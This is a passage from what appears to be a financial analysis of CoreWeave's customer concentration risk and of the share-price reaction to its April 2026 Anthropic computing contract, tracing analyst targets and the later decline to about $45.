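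Having both OpenAI and Anthropic as customers protects CoreWeave against some changes in the market. If businesses switch from ChatGPT to Claude, OpenAI may need less computing, but Anthropic will need more, so CoreWeave doesn't have to guess which company will win. This is probably the most useful diversification the deal brought.

Diversification doesn't help if demand for AI falls everywhere. Suppose CoreWeave has five equal customers, each with a 10 per cent chance of failing to renew or pay in a given year. If these risks are independent, the chance of losing three or more customers in the same year is about 0.9 per cent. Now suppose demand for AI slumps in one year out of ten, and each customer has a 70 per cent chance of dropping out in a slump and about a 3 per cent chance in other years. Each customer's overall risk is still 10 per cent, but the chance of losing three or more together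 rises to about 8.4 per cent. The sum of squared shares is 0.20 in both cases, so it doesn't reflect this added risk.

These probabilities are invented, but the mechanism is realistic. A slump would make it harder for AI developers to raise money and would reduce the rent CoreWeave could charge for any machines they gave up. CoreWeave's lenders would probably become more cautious at the same time. A technical advance that let customers do the same work with far fewer chips could also reduce demand from several of them at once. CoreWeave's annual report mentions such efficiency gains as something that could affect its growth.

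### Customers that build for themselves

Several of CoreWeave's largest customers could eventually do without it. CoreWeave warns in the same report that customers may develop competing services, redesign their systems to need less of its capacity, or buy from a competitor. longyield described CoreWeave as becoming "default overflow capacity" for the developers of leading AI models, with four or five main customers, several of which are building the kind of capacity they now rent. Microsoft and Meta have large data centers of their own, and Anthropic has started to lease dedicated sites and chips.

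The risk comes at renewal, and many of the big contracts end at about the same time. OpenAI's largest order runs to October 2030, its September 2025 order to May 2031, and Meta's first big order to December 2031. These three orders, together worth up to $32.6 billion, end within 14 months of each other. If Anthropic's contract lasts about five years from its first deliveries, it would end in the same period.

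CoreWeave would then have many machines to rent out again. Management argues that the company could withstand losing some of these customers. On the August 2026 call, Agrawal said that a typical five-year contract fully repays the debt on its equipment, so any later rent is extra income. CoreWeave had recently rented out Nvidia A100 chips, which date from 2020, under a contract that runs into 2029.

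The A100 contract is good evidence that old chips can stay useful longer than many people expected. But CoreWeave signed it during a severe shortage. Finding new customers for several large clusters at once would be much harder, especially if the old customers had left because they had built too much capacity themselves.

### Customers outside the AI laboratories

More broadly, management argues that AI is spreading to ordinary companies. CoreWeave had already presented its OpenAI and Meta contracts as diversification in November 2025. In August 2026, Intrator told analysts that AI was "no longer confined to frontier model labs". Besides Caterpillar and Isomorphic Labs, he named the trading firms Flow Traders and IMC and the defense contractor Leidos. IBM was using CoreWeave for experiments, and the carmaker Nissan was working with CoreWeave's engineers.

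Futurum Group's *CoreWeave Q2 FY 2026* supported this argument, saying that a wider range of businesses reduced the risk of depending on AI laboratories. Some of these customers earn their money outside AI, Caterpillar from machinery and Flow Traders from trading, so they could probably keep paying CoreWeave through an AI slump. But they might not renew if AI proved less useful to them than they had hoped.

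The amounts are mostly unknown, and the figures CoreWeave gave are small. By the second quarter, storage, ordinary processors, networking and software were bringing in over $400 million a year, about 4 per cent of that quarter's annualised revenue. CoreWeave had also booked more than $100 million a year of managed inference, up from $1 million a few months earlier. Intrator said CoreWeave's development tools had a broader set of customers than its core cloud, and he expected some of them to rent machines later. Agrawal said the August loan would help CoreWeave serve more businesses because lenders had accepted shorter contracts as security.

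Management can also point to the credit quality of its largest customers. In the rough model above, with a $7 billion Anthropic contract included, Meta and Microsoft account for 46 per cent of the backlog, and OpenAI and Anthropic for 31 per cent. Meta and Microsoft are both investment grade, so they are very likely to pay, and neither is an AI start-up. But they rent these machines for AI too, and a high credit rating doesn't make them likely to renew.

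Jane Street is the clearest example of a large customer with a different main business. Its $6 billion commitment is about 4.5 per cent of the September backlog. CoreWeave would need nearly three more contracts of that size to match OpenAI's commitments alone. Other such customers may be among the unnamed ones that signed early in the third quarter.

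## How investors priced the deal, in April and afterwards

CoreWeave's shares closed at $102 on 10 April 2026, the day it announced the Anthropic agreement, up from $92 the day before. By 7 December they were trading at about $45. The Anthropic contract can account for only part of the rise, and journalists haven't blamed it for the fall.

### The first day of trading

Published figures for the first day's gain range from 4 to 13 per cent because journalists checked the price at different times. Reuters' *CoreWeave strikes AI cloud deal with Anthropic, shares rise* (Sophia, 2026) reported a gain of about 4 per cent in early trading. An update the same day, *CoreWeave strikes AI cloud deal with Anthropic, shares surge* (Sophia, 2026), reported more than 13 per cent, and Forbes' *CoreWeave Announces Deal With Anthropic* (2026) also gave 13 per cent. The shares then slipped back and closed up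 10.87 per cent, which Bloomberg Law reported as 11 per cent.

Many articles report a rise of "more than 12 per cent". This was true whenever the price was above about $103, so the figure probably comes from a price taken during the day's trading. The closing price is better because it allows a fair comparison with other days and companies.

Trading volume also rose to 78.7 million shares, nearly three times the recent daily average, according to The Motley Fool's *Stock Market Today, April 10* (2026).

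### What the gain was worth

CoreWeave's *Form 10-Q* (2026) gives about 532 million shares at the end of March, and its *Definitive Proxy Statement (DEF 14A)* (2026) gives about 543 million on 15 April. The second count may include new shares sold to Jane Street that week. On these counts, a rise of $10 a share added $5.3 billion to $5.4 billion to CoreWeave's market value, and the whole company was worth about $55 billion.

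Some published market values are lower because they leave out the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each and belong to CoreWeave's directors and officers. In May, for example, Barchart's *D.A. Davidson Goes Neutral on CoreWeave* (2026) valued the company at $44.7 billion when the shares cost about $101. Those figures imply about 441 million shares, close to the number of Class A shares alone.

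Shareholders get only what remains of Anthropic's payments after CoreWeave has paid for chips, electricity, rent and interest, and they wait years for most of it. The $5.3 billion gain is therefore not an estimate of the contract's price. If investors expected CoreWeave to keep 10 cents of every dollar, only a contract of more than $50 billion would justify the gain.

Even if the contract were worth $13 billion, the top of its likely range, CoreWeave would have to keep about 41 cents of every dollar as profit to justify a $5.3 billion gain. *CoreWeave announced $28 billion in deal in 6 days* (vesperosint, 2026) traced a lower, unsupported figure of $6.8 billion to a single outlet, MarketMinute. At that value, CoreWeave would have to keep 78 cents of every dollar. CoreWeave was losing money at the time, so neither margin is realistic.

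Investors must therefore have been paying for more than the profit on this one contract. They may have expected Anthropic to order more, or taken the deal to mean that other AI developers would sign too. They may also have been reacting to other news.

### Separating the deal from everything else

Economists estimate an announcement's effect on a share price by subtracting the change they would have expected without it. The wider market barely moved on 10 April, with the S&P 500 index of large American companies falling 0.10 per cent and the Nasdaq Composite rising 0.35 per cent. Even if CoreWeave's shares normally moved three times as far as the Nasdaq, the market would explain only about one percentage point of their 11 per cent rise.

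Among other cloud companies, Amazon rose 2.0 per cent that day and Microsoft fell 0.6 per cent, but both are much larger than CoreWeave and have many other businesses. Nebius, a neocloud based in the Netherlands, is a closer match. By 13 April its shares had risen nearly 85 per cent since the start of the year, compared with 54 per cent for CoreWeave, according to the Miami Herald's *Bank of America revamps Nvidia-backed CoreWeave and Nebius stocks* (2026). So investors were already buying neoclouds before Anthropic signed with CoreWeave.

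CoreWeave's shares also moved a lot on ordinary days. On Monday 13 April they rose another 8.1 per cent, to $110.27, although CoreWeave had announced no new contract since Friday.

The Meta expansion makes the Anthropic deal's effect harder to isolate. CoreWeave's shares rose only 3.5 per cent on Thursday 9 April, when it announced Meta's $21 billion order, according to The Motley Fool's *Stock Market Today, April 9* (2026). That added about $1.7 billion to the company's value, less than a third of Friday's gain. If share gains were proportional to contract prices, Anthropic's contract would be worth over $60 billion. It is more likely that some investors took until Friday to respond to the Meta news, or that something else had held the price down on Thursday.

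One possible explanation is the debt CoreWeave was selling that week. It raised $5.25 billion, and Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises on CoreWeave’s Debt Offerings Totaling US$5.25 Billion* (2026) called the sale probably the largest of its kind. Of this, $3.5 billion was in notes convertible into shares at about $119.60 each. Investors who buy such notes often protect themselves against a fall in the share price by short selling, or borrowing shares and selling them. This can push the price down around the time of the note sale.

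Another part of the same sale could have pushed the share price up. CoreWeave (2026) paid banks $430.5 million for "capped calls", contracts that offset the dilution of existing shareholders if the share price rises above $119.60, up to a limit of $230. CoreWeave warned that the banks might buy shares to protect themselves when it set the terms of the notes or shortly afterwards, which could raise the price. It based those terms on Thursday's closing price, so some of this buying may have happened on Friday.

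The capped calls covered about 29 million shares. If the banks bought a third of that number on Friday, their purchases would have made up about an eighth of the day's trading. But buyers of the notes may have been selling shares at the same time, so it is unclear whether the debt sale raised or lowered the share price overall.

The Anthropic news was probably still the main reason for Friday's jump, because the market was flat and the gain was three times Thursday's. But the size of its effect is uncertain, so the $5.3 billion is best treated as the combined effect of the week's news.

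### Akamai's larger jumps

Akamai's shares rose even more on its deals with Anthropic. In May they rose more than 26 per cent in late trading after Akamai reported a $1.8 billion order from an unnamed AI developer. Bloomberg identified the developer as Anthropic the next day. The shares jumped more than 20 per cent in after-hours trading on 24 September, when Akamai announced its $11.6 billion contract with Anthropic (Riley, 2026, *Akamai shares jump more than 20% on $11.6B Anthropic computing deal*).

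The larger contract thus produced the smaller jump in share price. The May order came with Akamai's quarterly results, which may have pleased investors for other reasons. The order was also evidence that Akamai could sell computing to a leading AI developer, which investors already knew by September. Similarly, CoreWeave already served OpenAI and Meta in April, so one more AI developer was less of a surprise.

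Akamai also disclosed the price and said that the equipment would cost about $5.5 billion, which leaves $6.1 billion for running costs, financing and profit, while CoreWeave's investors had no such figures. But Akamai gave Anthropic a warrant to buy up to about 5 per cent of Akamai shares at $111.33 each, so Anthropic could share in the gains its orders produced. CoreWeave announced no similar arrangement.

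The percentages are not strictly comparable. CoreWeave's 11 per cent is a closing figure from a full day of heavy trading. Far fewer people trade after hours, so a few buyers can move the price a long way.

### What analysts said in April

Several brokers raised their price targets for CoreWeave within days. A price target is an analyst's estimate of what a share will be worth, usually in a year.

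| Broker | Rating | Old target | New target |
|---|---|---|---|
| D.A. Davidson | Buy | $125 | $175 |
| Roth Capital | Buy | $110 | $135 |
| Bank of America | Buy | $100 | $120 |
| Bernstein | Underperform | $56 | $67 |

D.A. Davidson said the Meta and Anthropic deals were signs that CoreWeave was becoming the neocloud of choice for leading AI developers (Suresh, 2026, *Why Did CRWV Stock Surge More Than 8% Today?*). Roth called the two deals "unusual and remarkable", even by the AI industry's standards. The average price target on 13 April was $123.50, about 12 per cent above that day's close.

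Bank of America's analyst, Tal Liani, gave the most detailed reasons. He thought the announcement suggested a "meaningful deal size with expansion potential" and liked that CoreWeave had added another customer. He raised his forecast for CoreWeave's 2027 revenue growth by eight percentage points, to 94 per cent. CoreWeave expected revenue of $12 billion to $13 billion in 2026, so the change adds only about $1 billion to 2027 revenue, from the Meta and Anthropic deals together. Part of the increase in his price target came from valuing CoreWeave more highly relative to its results, because it was growing faster than comparable companies.

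Liani also said that CoreWeave's financing risk had "moderated" after its $8.5 billion loan in March, because the company was borrowing for capacity that customers had already ordered. This was the weakest part of his case, because a signed contract makes machines less likely to stand idle, but CoreWeave still has to find the money to build them.

Bernstein was the main sceptic. Its new target was 39 per cent below the market price, according to *Bernstein raises CoreWeave stock price target on Meta deal*. Before the two deals, *Bernstein reiterates CoreWeave stock Underperform on hyperscaler concerns* reported that the broker doubted CoreWeave would benefit from AI demand in the long term and was concerned about its heavy debt and cash burn. Bernstein had already assumed that CoreWeave would sign $35 billion of new contracts over two years. Meta's order alone supplied three fifths of that,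 so Bernstein saw much of the new business as contracts it had already forecast, signed earlier than expected.

D.A. Davidson changed its mind within weeks and lowered its rating to Neutral in May, because it doubted that CoreWeave could earn enough given its margins and dependence on debt. It also wanted to see less selling by insiders. vesperosint counted about $1.03 billion of such sales in late March and April. The founders sold under plans they had adopted in November 2025, so their sales are poor evidence of what they thought of the Anthropic deal.

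### From $117 to $45

The table follows CoreWeave's shares through 2026. Approximate prices for May and 4 December are worked out from percentages in press reports.

| Date | Share price |
|---|---|
| 30 March | $69 |
| 9 April | $92 |
| 10 April | $102 |
| 13 April | $110 |
| 15 April | $117 |
| May, after first-quarter results | about $115 |
| Later in May | about $101 |
| High point of the autumn rebound | $57 |
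| 4 December | about $48 |
| 7 December, early trading | $45 |

CoreWeave's shares began rising before the Anthropic announcement on 10 April. Of the $48 rise between 30 March and 15 April, $23 came before the announcement, $10 that day and $15 afterwards. Press reports credited the later gains to the two big contracts and higher price targets. Jane Street then bought $1 billion of new shares at $109 each, about 7 per cent below the market price.

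CoreWeave's shares fell after it reported first-quarter results on 7 May. Revenue beat forecasts, but the loss of $1.40 a share was larger than the $1.20 analysts had expected. CoreWeave also raised the low end of its 2026 capital spending forecast from $30 billion to $31 billion, as Barchart's *CoreWeave Stock Falls as the AI Growth Story Slows Down* reported. Wells Fargo thought investors had overreacted and raised its price target from $135 to $155, according to Miami Herald's *Wells Fargo revamps CoreWeave stock price target for 2026* (2026).

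CoreWeave's shares fell again that month after an AI deal between Google's parent company, Alphabet, and the investment firm Blackstone. About six weeks after the Anthropic news, they were slightly below their closing price on 10 April, the day it came out.

CoreWeave's shareholders did better over the summer. The company joined the Nasdaq-100 on 22 June, so funds that track the index had to buy its shares. The shares rose again in August after the second-quarter results.

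In October investors turned against companies that were borrowing heavily to build data centers. On 8 October CoreWeave's shares fell 7 per cent, Nebius's 6 per cent and Oracle's 5 per cent, while those of cloud software companies overall barely moved (Moadel 2026, *CoreWeave Sinks 7% as Financed AI Buildout Names Sell Off*). A general loss of faith in cloud computing should have hurt the software companies too, so the comparison supports Moadel's view that the problem was how the builders were paying for their expansion.

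CoreWeave's shares lost more than 40 per cent of their value in the month before 10 November. Wheatley attributed this to the same fears about rising interest rates that had pushed up CoreWeave's bond yields. The third-quarter results that evening lifted the shares by more than 5 per cent in late trading. CoreWeave again lost more per share than analysts had expected, but it forecast adjusted operating income of about $1.3 billion for the year, above the $1.07 billion they had expected.

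The shares recovered to $56.93 and then fell again, by 16 per cent, according to *CoreWeave-Aktie* (2026). On 7 December they fell a further 5.5 per cent in early trading, to $45.31. dpa-AFX's *AKTIE IM FOKUS* (2026) attributed the fall to CoreWeave's sale of new shares, which reduces each existing shareholder's stake in the company.

Jane Street was again the main buyer in that sale, despite a large paper loss on its April purchase (Ehsan, 2026, *Wall Street's Most Secretive Trading Firm Triples Down on CoreWeave Stock*). At $45.31 each, the shares it had bought for $1 billion were worth about $416 million. Jane Street also needs the computing it has ordered from CoreWeave, so its willingness to invest more is weaker evidence of the shares' value than an ordinary investor's purchase would be.

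At that price the shares were 56 per cent below their close on 10 April and well below even Bernstein's target. Bernstein's worries about debt had proved justified, but its worry about competition from the hyperscalers had not so far, because CoreWeave had sold nearly all its capacity and raised its prices.

CoreWeave's debt also made the fall in its shares steeper. At the 10 April close, its shares were worth about $55 billion, and it had owed $24.9 billion at the end of March, about $80 billion in total. At the December price, the same number of shares was worth about $25 billion, and CoreWeave had owed nearly $47 billion at the end of September, about $72 billion in total. The shares had therefore lost more than half their value, while the combined value of shares and debt, counting the debt at face value, had fallen by only about a tenth. But CoreWeave had spent much of the extra $22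 billion of debt on new equipment, so investors now valued the company at less than in April even though it had grown.
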